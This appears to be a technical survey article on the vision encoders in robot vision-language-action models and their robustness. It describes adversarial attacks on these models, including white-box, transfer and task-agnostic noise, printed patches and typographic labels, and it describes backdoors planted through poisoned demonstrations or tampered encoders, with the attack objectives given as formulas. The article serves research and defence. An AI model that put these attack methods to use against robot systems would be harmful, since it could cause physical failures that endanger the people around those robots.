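# Robustness and vulnerability of vision encoders in robot foundation models

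## Vision encoders and the robot policies built on them

A robot foundation model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It can attempt many tasks because it was trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which produces text from images and text, and training it further on robot data to produce motor commands. The model's vision encoder turns each camera image into a sequence of vectors, and the later parts of the model work from those vectors, not from the pixels.

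Robot developers rarely design their own vision encoders. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) points out that three well-known policies, SmolVLA, π0.5 and OpenVLA, inherited their encoders from existing VLMs, and that their developers published no trials of alternatives on the finished robot models. Much of what these robots can perceive was therefore determined some years earlier by people training encoders to match web photographs with captions. Whether the inherited encoder determines how a robot handles changed lighting or deliberate attacks is an empirical question.

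### From camera image to motor command

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developers documented every part. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model takes one image of 224 by 224 pixels and one instruction as input. With three colour values per pixel, the image contains 150,528 numbers.

The encoder is a vision transformer, and Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, lay out how such a network works. It cuts the image into small squares that do not overlap, maps the pixels of each square to a vector, adds a code for the square's position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention. In each layer every vector takes up a weighted mix of all the others:

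$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned projections of the vectors, and $d_k$ is the width of $K$. The final output vectors are the image tokens. Dividing a 224 by 224 pixel image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 tokens. The count grows quickly with resolution. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), a paper on a family of VLMs with the same kind of encoder, lists 1,024 tokens for an image 448 pixels wide and 4,096 for one 896 pixels wide. OpenVLA's developers tried 384 pixels but stayed with 224, because robot performance did not improve and training took three times as long.

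Because the encoder mixes information between tokens, each token depends on more than its own square of the picture. A change in one corner, such as an adversarial sticker, can therefore alter all 256 tokens.

OpenVLA's fused vision encoder processes each image separately through SigLIP and DINOv2, which together have about 600 million parameters by the developers' count. Each outputs 256 vectors, one per image patch. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the paper on the successor OpenVLA-OFT, explains that the model concatenates the two vectors for each patch, so the number of tokens stays at 256 and only their width grows. A projector then maps each concatenated vector into the language model's input space. The original OpenVLA paper describes a projector with two layers, while the OpenVLA-OFT paper describes one with three. The language model is Llama 2, with 32 layers and,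 according to *ROCKET* (2026), a width of 4,096.

The 588 colour values of one square reach the language model as 4,096 numbers, and the whole picture as roughly a million, seven times as many as it started with. The encoder changes which differences between two images are large, which are small and which disappear.

Llama 2 takes the image tokens and the words of the instruction as one sequence and outputs seven action tokens that encode a small displacement and rotation of the gripper and whether it opens or closes. Each action token takes one of 256 values, which the developers defined by dividing the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements into equal bins. They replaced the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with these bins. The model produces about six seven-token commands per second on a single consumer graphics card.

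Other policies keep this layout but change the sizes and the action head, the final part, which produces the motor commands. OpenVLA-OFT replaces the vocabulary trick with a small four-layer network that outputs continuous values, and it sends the pictures from several cameras through one shared encoder. π0.5 takes its encoder from PaliGemma, a VLM. *PaliGemma* (2024) reports that the model joins a 400-million-parameter SigLIP to a two-billion-parameter language model. Zeng and She give the interface as 256 tokens of width 2,048 for each image. The robots in *π0.5* (2025) use three cameras to control movement, one facing forward and one on each wrist, which makes 768 image tokens per decision. *SmolVLA* (2025) presents an open model designed to be cheap to train and run. Zeng and She give its interface as 64 tokens of width 960, about a seventeenth of the numbers that OpenVLA's language model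 receives.

π0.5 generates movement by flow matching. During training the developers blend a demonstrated sequence of actions $a$ with random noise $\omega$,

$$a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\omega,\qquad \tau\in[0,1],$$

and train a separate set of weights, the "action expert", to predict the difference $\omega-a$. In use, the action expert starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, and the robot receives target positions 50 times a second. Before any of that, the same model writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate". With $o$ for the camera images and joint positions, $\ell$ for the instruction and $\hat\ell$ for the subtask, the developers write the policy as

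$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell).$$

The images appear in both factors. Bad image tokens can therefore spoil the plan as well as the movement that carries it out.

For the question of how much depends on the encoder, a coarser notation is enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Retain*, a benchmark of retrained robot policies, write

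$$a=g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x),\,\ell,\,s\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder with its projector, $g_\phi$ is the rest of the policy, $x$ the images and $s$ the state of the robot. If two scenes produce the same tokens, nothing in $g_\phi$ can tell them apart, unless the robot's own joint readings happen to differ. If the tokens move although nothing relevant in the scene has changed, $g_\phi$ has to cope with input that it may never have received in training.

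Robot training offers no guarantee on either count. Most VLAs learn by imitation, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, set down the usual loss. For a single demonstration it comes to

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action at step $t$, in view of the instruction and of everything the robot has observed up to then. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all demonstrations. The loss falls when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. It contains no term for images outside the demonstrations.

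### What each training objective favours

Robotics mainly uses two families of vision encoder. Contrastive image-text encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match images with their captions. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2 and V-JEPA, learn from images or video without captions or labels.

CLIP set the pattern for the first family. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th image and $\mathbf{y}_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length one. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

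$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right),$$

with a learned scale $t$. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$.

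SigLIP drops the competition within the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ combinations of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}\left(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j+b\right)}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. (The formula here follows the paper's pseudocode, where the sign of the bias $b$ fits its starting value. The paper's typeset formula has the opposite sign.) Training starts with $t=10$ and $b=-10$, so a random image-text pair begins with a match probability of about one in 22,000, close to the true rate in a large batch. In practice, the sigmoid loss uses less memory than CLIP's loss and performs better with batches below about 16,000. The change of loss barely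 changes which features are useful to encode, and CLIP and SigLIP can be treated as similar for robustness.

Both losses reward the encoder for keeping information that distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch. Suppose that a batch contains a photograph captioned "a red mug on a table". The encoder needs to represent the mug, and also its colour if the batch contains a blue mug. It has almost no use for the mug's distance from the table edge, because hardly any captions on the web mention such distances. The encoder may still keep this information, but neither loss rewards it for doing so. Both losses also act on a single vector for the whole image, whereas a VLA takes the grid of tokens as input, which the losses shape only indirectly.

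DINOv2 comes from the opposite complaint. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argue that captions only approximate what is in a picture and that detail at the level of pixels may never surface under their guidance. Their method uses two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. Both copies receive different crops of the same picture, and each turns its summary vector into a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher. The loss at the level of the whole image is the cross-entropy between them:

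$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}=-\sum p_t\log p_s$$

A second loss works on single squares. The training code hides some squares from the student but not from the teacher, and for each hidden square $i$ the student has to reproduce the teacher's output at that place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}=-\sum_i p_{ti}\log p_{si}$$

An encoder that gave every image the same output would trivially satisfy both formulas. A centring step on the teacher's side discourages this, as does a third term, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log d_{n,i}$, where $d_{n,i}$ is the distance between image $i$'s vector and its nearest neighbour. This term pushes the two apart.

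The image-level loss favours features that two crops of a picture share and discounts the position of each crop. The square-level loss favours tokens that hold enough information about their surroundings to predict the contents of a hidden square, which requires some record of shape, edges and the extent of objects. Unlike the caption losses, it trains the grid of tokens that a VLA uses. The two aims can conflict. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that the quality of individual tokens declines during long training runs in encoders above about 300 million parameters. They added a training phase called Gram anchoring to counter this, trained an encoder of seven billion parameters, and distilled it into smaller ones. How an encoder handles fine spatial detail thus depends on its size and length of training as well as its objective.

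V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, learns from video. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, hide about 90 percent of a clip of roughly three seconds and train the encoder $E_\theta$ together with a predictor $P_\phi$. From the visible part $x$, the predictor has to produce the features of the hidden part $y$, given its position $\Delta_y$:

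$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\big\|P_\phi\big(E_\theta(x),\Delta_y\big)-\text{sg}\big(\bar E_\theta(y)\big)\big\|_1$$

The bar marks a moving average of the encoder, and $\text{sg}$ means that no gradient flows through the target. Both techniques keep the encoder from collapsing to a constant output. Because the target consists of features rather than pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact grain of a carpet. Bardes and colleagues trained the same network once to predict pixels and once to predict features. With the encoder's weights unchanged, the version trained on features classified 73.7 percent of clips correctly on a dataset of human actions, against 68.6 percent for the version trained on pixels. On a dataset where classification depends on motion, they scored 66.2 and 66.0 percent. Predicting features looks useful for robots because sensor noise is unpredictable.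 But a small loose screw on a workbench is also hard to predict, and the encoder may leave it out too, because the objective doesn't account for which details matter.

The robotics literature has drawn a rule of thumb from these differences, which is that contrastive encoders supply meaning, self-supervised encoders supply geometry, and a fused encoder supplies both. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), repeats this rule to explain why many developers combine SigLIP and DINOv2. The rule is a reasonable hypothesis given the encoders' losses, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. OpenVLA's developers compared policies built on three complete VLMs and found that the one with the fused encoder scored about 10 percentage points higher than the next best, which was built on LLaVA. They credited the fused encoder's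 spatial reasoning, but complete VLMs differ in more than their encoders, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The rule's claim about meaning is its weaker part. Oquab and colleagues report that DINOv2 beats OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on most of their image-level and pixel-level benchmarks, and Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 performs about as well as CLIP's descendants on image-level tasks. A self-supervised encoder evidently does distinguish kinds of object. It lacks a link from its vectors to words, but in a VLA the projector and the language model can learn that link afterwards. A proper test of the rule would change only the encoder in a robot policy and keep everything else fixed.

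### Which robot models use which encoder

The survey groups published VLAs by whether they use a caption-trained encoder, a self-supervised encoder, a fused encoder, or a complete pretrained VLM with its existing encoder. Caption-trained encoders are standard. Using DINOv2 alone is less common, and the survey gives LexVLA as an example.

Most figures in the following table come from the VLA-Retain benchmark, for which Xu, Chen and colleagues counted parameters in the released model files. The SmolVLA entries come from Zeng and She.

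| Robot model | Vision encoder | Encoder and projector | Whole model | Share | Action head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | SigLIP and DINOv2, fused | 802.3 million | 7.54 billion | 10.64% | direct regression |
| π0.5 | SigLIP, from PaliGemma | 412.4 million | 3.62 billion | 11.40% | flow matching |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | Qwen3.5 vision transformer | 331.4 million | 2.69 billion | 12.34% | flow matching |
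| NORA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL vision transformer | 668.7 million | 3.99 billion | 16.77% | flow matching and FAST, a compact code for actions |
| X-VLA | DaViT | 362.8 million | 0.88 billion | 41.26% | flow matching |
| SmolVLA | SigLIP, from SmolVLM2 | not counted | 0.45 billion | not counted | separate action expert |

InternVLA-A1.5, from 2026, is the newest of the six. Both it and NORA-1.5 use encoders from the Qwen series of VLMs, which suggests that some developers now choose a VLM for its overall strength and use the encoder that comes with it.

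The parameter counts are somewhat uncertain. OpenVLA's developers put their fused encoder at 600 million parameters, but the encoder and projector in the released successor total 802 million. A small projector probably doesn't explain the gap. Zeng and She describe π0.5 as a 3.3-billion-parameter model, while the table lists 3.62 billion.

A more serious difficulty is that no two rows of the table differ only in the encoder. InternVLA-A1.5 and π0.5 both use flow matching, but they differ in language model, training data and size. If one of them handles a moved camera better, the table does not show why. The encoder's share of parameters does not measure its influence either, because in every row all camera input passes through the encoder, whether it makes up a tenth of the model or two fifths.

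### Three meanings of robustness

In papers on robot policies the word "robustness" covers three properties, each with its own test.

The first is performance under ordinary distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in training without anyone intending harm, such as when a lamp burns out or a cleaner nudges the camera. Researchers measure the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, over a sample of such conditions. Because this rate is an average, a policy that succeeds in 90 percent of the altered scenes is robust in this sense, no matter what happens in the other 10 percent.

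Resistance to computed attacks concerns the worst case instead. An attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the image that does the most damage among all changes in a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(x+\delta,\ell),\,a\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's output is from the correct action $a$. The set may allow every pixel to change by an amount too small for a person to notice. It may instead allow any content inside one region, which produces an adversarial patch that an attacker can print and place on the table. A policy can do well under all the lighting and camera variations in a benchmark and still fail under these attacks, because random variation almost never matches the direction of change that an optimiser finds. The attack also does not need to succeed on every frame. Li and colleagues stress that errors compound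 over a sequence of movements, so one misread frame can disrupt the steps that follow.

A model's integrity depends on how it was trained. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody hid in the model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view, such as a particular coaster beside the plate. A backdoored model is designed to behave normally on clean images, so a high success rate is no evidence that a model has no backdoor. Even tests across a wide range of lighting and camera positions will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger. Robot developers are exposed to this risk because they build on models and data that others produced. The weights of SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 are available, but according to the OpenVLA paper, their training data was not released. Li and colleagues identify the robot demonstrations as another source of risk, since these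 often come from many contributors whom nobody has vetted.

The three properties require different evidence, so a result on one does not support a conclusion about another. For example, retraining on noisy images may well help with a cheap camera, but a separate experiment is needed to show whether it also makes an adversarial patch less effective.

### What an attacker can reach

An attack result means little unless readers know what the attacker had access to. Attacks on trained models differ in how much access they require.

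In a white-box attack, the attacker has all the weights of the victim model. The attacker can therefore compute the exact gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and search for the perturbation $\delta$ by routine optimisation. This is the strongest setting, and it is realistic for open models such as OpenVLA, which anyone can download.

Somewhat weaker is an attacker who has only the encoder. A company may keep its robot policy secret while building it on SigLIP, whose weights are public. The attacker cannot compute the effect on the robot's movements but can look for a $\delta$ that drives the image tokens as far as possible from their proper values,

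$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|,$$

and hope that the rest of the policy stumbles. This is a transfer attack, the general name for an attack that somebody computes on one model and uses against another whose weights they do not have. The stand-in can also be a complete robot policy of a similar kind. How good a stand-in the public encoder makes depends on whether the robot's developers changed it. Li and colleagues describe the usual practice as leaving the encoder frozen or adjusting it lightly, whereas OpenVLA's developers retrained theirs along with the rest, so the public SigLIP and DINOv2 are its ancestors and not exact copies.

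An attacker with query access does not have the model's weights but can submit images, observe the resulting actions, and improve the attack by trial and error. An attacker with neither weights nor query access can only prepare something in advance and place it in the camera's view.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through access to training. They may add altered demonstrations to a shared dataset, or publish a tampered-with encoder for others to build on. They may then need no contact with the finished robot except to show it the trigger.

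Attacks differ in delivery as well as access. An attacker who wants to change the pixels between the camera and the model must break into the robot's software. Placing a printed patch or an everyday object requires only entry to the room, but the object has to work from many angles and under changing light. Li and colleagues regard the encoder as the main route by which both kinds of adversarial image change reach the policy.

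### The simulated test suites

Most results in this field come from four simulated benchmarks. One of them, LIBERO, is a set of tabletop manipulation tasks for a robot arm. Its usual test has 40 tasks in four groups, which vary the spatial arrangement, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. Current policies score close to the maximum, and all five in the VLA-Retain comparison have success rates of at least 94 percent. They reach those rates after fine-tuning on LIBERO's own demonstrations, so a LIBERO score applies to a particular fine-tuned model, not the general model of the same name.

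*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) extends these tasks with seven controlled disturbances: camera view, lighting, background, sensor noise, the robot's starting state, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. The evaluation set that Xu, Chen and colleagues used has 10,030 episodes, and only about 54 percent of them alter the camera view, lighting, background or noise. An overall LIBERO-Plus score therefore partly measures performance that depends little on the encoder, and the scores for single disturbances are more informative. The benchmark also comes with training data that contain five of the seven disturbances, so for a policy trained on those data, these five are no longer unfamiliar shifts.

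SimplerEnv recreates the scenes of existing real-robot experiments in a simulator, so that researchers can run a policy trained on real camera images without the physical robot. The rendered images differ from real camera images, which is itself a distribution shift for the encoder.

In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door and a few blocks is given five instructions in a row. The score is the average number of instructions the robot completes before its first failure. In the hardest standard setting, developers train on three versions of the desk and test on a fourth with different textures and a different layout.

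## Tests of the encoders on their own

Researchers can test a vision encoder without a robot by freezing it, feeding it altered images, and measuring how much its output changes or how often a simple classifier on top of it is still correct. Most of this work covers noise computed by an attacker and ordinary image changes such as blur. A smaller body of work covers printed words, which can mislead encoders trained on captions.

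### Ordinary image change

Researchers usually test an encoder on its own with a linear probe. They run labelled photographs through the frozen encoder and train a single linear layer to predict each label from the encoder's summary vector. Because the layer is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects what information the encoder makes available. Siméoni and colleagues trained probes for DINOv3 and eight other encoders on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then tested the probes on images that differ from ImageNet in known ways.

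Two of their tests resemble what happens to robots. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, consists of ordinary ImageNet test photographs that software has damaged. It has 15 kinds of damage, including sensor noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Write $E_{c,s}$ for the share of wrong labels under damage $c$ at strength $s$. The mean corruption error is then

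$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}},$$

usually as a percentage. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012, and dividing by its errors keeps the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. Lower is better. A score of 30 means roughly 30 percent of AlexNet's errors, which is different from mislabelling 30 percent of the images.

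ObjectNet contains new photographs rather than damaged copies of existing ones. Workers hired online photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions to turn the object, move the camera or change the background. The image quality is fine, but a chair may be lying on its side in a bathroom. The score is plain accuracy, so higher is better.

| Encoder | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Corruption error, ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ObjectNet accuracy |
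|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | self-supervised | 88.4 | 19.6 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2, largest version | self-supervised | 87.3 | 24.1 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | self-supervised | 85.9 | 31.2 | 69.7 |
| Franca | self-supervised | 84.8 | 40.0 | 54.5 |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 22.7 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 30.0 | 78.6 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | captions | 87.9 | 33.0 | 71.9 |

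DINOv2's corruption error is about a fifth lower than that of SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, but it scores 12 points lower on ObjectNet. DINOv2's probe is slightly less accurate on undamaged photographs, so its lower corruption error comes from losing less accuracy when images are damaged. If these results carried over to robots, DINOv2 would cope better with a noisy camera, and SigLIP 2 would cope better with an object in an unfamiliar pose.

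The other rows don't support a general difference between self-supervised and caption-trained encoders. DINOv3, which is also self-supervised, has the lowest corruption error in the table and matches SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet, so DINOv2's weakness on ObjectNet evidently does not come from training without captions. Franca, also trained without captions, comes last on both tests, and the spread among self-supervised encoders is wider than the gap between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. It is hard to tell why DINOv3 does better than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, because the two differ in size, data and training method.

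The training data of DINOv2 and DINOv3 include ImageNet photographs without their labels, and ImageNet-C consists of damaged ImageNet-style pictures. This familiarity may raise both encoders' scores on ImageNet-C but would not help them on ObjectNet.

The encoders in the table also differ from those used in robots. The largest DINOv2 has 1.1 billion parameters, more than OpenVLA's developers report for their whole fused encoder, and Siméoni and colleagues used images 448 or 512 pixels wide, while OpenVLA uses 224. The probe also takes only the summary vector, whereas a VLA takes the grid of image tokens. In an experiment closer to how a VLA uses an encoder, Siméoni and colleagues trained an object detector on the frozen DINOv3's image tokens and tested it on COCO-O, a set of pictures with clutter, occlusion and unusual lighting. The detector scored 66.4 on COCO-O and 65.6 on ordinary pictures,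 on a measure of how well it finds objects and places boxes around them. A detector built on a version of the Perception Encoder scored 64.0 on COCO-O and 65.3 on ordinary pictures. DINOv3's tokens seem to stay useful under such changes, but the comparison doesn't include SigLIP or DINOv2.

A probe measures accuracy on a particular task. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the movement of the encoder's output directly. They applied nine common edits, such as JPEG compression, changes in brightness and several kinds of blur, each at five settings. Let $P(x,k)$ be image $x$ after an edit at setting $k$, and let $f$ give a summary vector of length one. Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that holds the vectors of all versions of the image:

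$$R=\min_{c}\;\max_{k}\;\big\|f(P(x,k))-c\big\|_2$$

A radius of 0 means that the edit has no effect on the output, and 1 is the worst possible value. The tests covered four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. A fair comparison of the training methods uses CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same architecture and size. In that comparison, DINOv2's output changed less under six of the nine edits, including JPEG compression (a radius of 0.038 against 0.084), Gaussian noise and changes in brightness. CLIP's output changed less under the other three, including out-of-focus blur (0.108 against 0.146). The larger DINOv2 was steadier than the smaller one, but the larger CLIP models were mostly less steady than the smaller ones.

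The comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 has a weakness that Liu and colleagues do not address. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outputs of some encoders are not centred on zero. If all of an encoder's vectors point in roughly the same direction, a radius of 0.1 covers a larger share of the space the encoder uses. The same radius can therefore be a small disturbance in one encoder and a serious one in another.

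The measure works better within a single encoder, where Liu and colleagues found that classification accuracy falls roughly linearly as the radius grows. The losses were moderate. When CLIP classified ImageNet photographs by matching them to captions, its accuracy fell from 68.4 to 59.0 percent under the edit that hurt it most, simulated frosted glass. The accuracy of a probe on the largest DINOv2 fell from 86.6 to 82.2 percent under its most harmful edit, out-of-focus blur. The classifier types and encoder sizes differ, so the smaller loss is weak evidence about the effect of DINOv2's training.

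### Computed noise

Attackers usually compute noise for one task, such as making a classifier give the wrong label. A task-agnostic attack, the kind open to someone who has only the encoder, pushes the encoder's output away from its original value instead. Pulfer and colleagues define it as

$$\min_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\tfrac{8}{255}.$$

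The vector $\mu$ is the encoder's average output over a set of images, and subtracting it corrects the off-centre problem. A cosine of 1 means the output still points the same way, and a cosine of 0 means it has turned by a right angle. The constraint limits the change in each colour value to 8 levels out of 255. The attack starts from the original image and takes 50 small steps against the gradient. In most experiments the researchers also fixed the overall strength of the noise, which works out to a typical change of about 2.5 levels per colour value. A person would be unlikely to notice the noise.

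They ran the attack on the smallest DINOv2, with one classifier and one segmentation model (which labels every pixel) on top. In their earlier tests of the same encoder with ordinary edits, blur, JPEG compression and doubled brightness each left classification accuracy above 94 percent, compared with 96.3 percent on unedited images. The computed noise reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent and segmentation quality from 81.4 to 11.6 on a scale of 100. An attack computed specifically for segmentation reduced segmentation quality slightly further, to 9.2, but left classification accuracy at 40.6 percent.

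The attack worked better when it targeted the grid of image tokens, the part that a VLA uses, than when it targeted the summary vector. Targeting the summary vector left classification accuracy at 7.9 percent.

Other encoders did no better under attack. CLIP's accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell from 56 percent to 0.03 percent. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 takes its encoder, without using PaliGemma's language model. The attack lowered the model's captioning score on ordinary photographs from 131.4 to 16.4 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote. The model described one attacked picture of a dog leaping for a frisbee as a toy on a surface with a bin in the background.

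*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable" to such attacks. After 30 steps of the attack, the cosine between the original and altered outputs was between 0.01 and 0.12 for all eight versions of DINOv2. It was −0.02, 0.13 and 0.10 for three sizes of OpenCLIP. The researchers measured the two families on different sets of images, so a ranking would be unsafe, but OpenCLIP shows no sign of an advantage. None of these encoders had adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attack.

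Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested whether training without labels makes encoders more robust, in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on ImageNet's labels. All eight used the same network, a ResNet-50 with 23.5 million parameters, and the same training photographs, so the study isolates the effect of the training method better than most. They conclude that the self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet, but only four of the seven beat the supervised encoder, which kept 34.5 percent accuracy averaged over the attacks. The best of the four, MoCoV3, kept 40.5 percent. The other three did slightly worse than the supervised encoder, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which kept 34.2 percent.

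The advantage mostly disappeared in tasks that depend on location. Every encoder lost 73 to 78 percent of its score in segmentation and 75 to 85 percent in detecting people, where the supervised encoder's loss was in the middle. These two results are probably the more relevant ones for robot manipulation, which also depends heavily on location. However, the study is a limited guide to current robots because it includes neither DINOv2 nor any caption-trained encoder. Its results also depended on the network, with DINO becoming more robust and MoCoV3 less robust when a vision transformer was used.

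An attacker who has only a public encoder also needs the noise to work on the models developers adapt from it. Pulfer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Noise made for one encoder seldom disturbed a different one, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. They then adapted DINOv2 to classify ImageNet photographs, once with LoRA and once by full retraining, and attacked both versions with noise made for the original. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, gave little protection. Accuracy under attack was 10.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for the unchanged encoder. After full retraining, it was 92.4 percent. Results for two other encoders were similar.

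Whether the encoder is frozen, lightly adapted or fully retrained therefore seems to matter at least as much as which encoder is chosen. A robot policy with a frozen or lightly adapted public encoder would be exposed to noise that anyone can compute. A policy with a fully retrained encoder would be much less exposed, unless an attacker obtained the retrained weights and computed new noise from them. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image defeats the attack, so this kind of noise is unlikely to work as a printed adversarial patch.

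### The same attacks inside a vision-language model

Before 2025, the closest thing to a controlled comparison of VLA encoders came from VLMs. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested four models that had the same seven-billion-parameter language model, Vicuna, but different encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on ImageNet labels. They attacked each model on 1,000 examples per dataset, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. They used a weak attack that takes a single step along the gradient and a strong one, Auto-PGD, that takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size automatically.

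| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, weak attack | Captions, strong attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 73.9 | 27.6 |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 94.1 | 7.3 | 74.5 | 30.4 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 81.8 | 2.1 | 64.8 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 101.6 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 68.4 | 20.8 |

The caption columns give CIDEr scores and the question columns give accuracy in percent. Under the weak attack, the models with caption-trained encoders (CLIP and SigLIP) kept more of their performance than the other two, at least in absolute terms, but part of this lead came from their higher scores before the attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that web images had exposed these encoders to more variety. Under the strong attack, the scores of all four models collapsed, and differences of a few points between such low scores have no practical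 value. A larger language model did not consistently improve the results.

The attacks in this experiment used the gradient of the whole VLM, so the scores also depend on the projector and the language model. The later attack on PaliGemma shows that SigLIP itself is vulnerable, because noise computed from the encoder alone was enough to ruin the captions.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested fused encoders like OpenVLA's. One model paired DINOv2 with SigLIP and another paired it with CLIP, and the attack altered only the image given to DINOv2. The caption score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 in the model with CLIP and from 125.9 to 25.2 in the model with SigLIP, where accuracy on questions also dropped from 79.4 to 37.8 percent. The clean SigLIP input therefore preserved some performance, but not much. A second encoder adds another route for an attack, and a language model that never saw contradictory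 tokens in training has not learned which encoder to rely on when they disagree.

### Printed words

Caption training encourages an encoder to represent text in images, because web captions often repeat words visible in the photograph, such as the name on a shop front or the brand on a packet. The CLIP and SigLIP losses both reward an encoder for mapping a printed word close to the same word in a caption. As a result, a note with the word "cup" on it pulls the image vector towards "a photo of a cup", even when the note is stuck to a bottle. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The attacker needs only a pen and paper, with no access to the model.

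*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) summarises earlier work on the mechanism. Each self-attention layer of a vision transformer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Work on Dyslexify, a defence for CLIP, traced the effect to a small set of heads in the later layers, which copy information about printed words from the image tokens into the summary vector. Switching off these heads makes CLIP less likely to follow the label and requires no retraining, but it does not remove the problem. It may help a VLA less than a classifier, because the VLA takes the image tokens, which contain the information about the word before the heads copy it.

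Iranmanesh and Liu report that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26 percentage points on SCAM, a benchmark of photographs with real handwritten labels. They add that words inserted by software had nearly the same effect as handwritten ones, and that SigLIP is also vulnerable, although it is trained with a different loss function.

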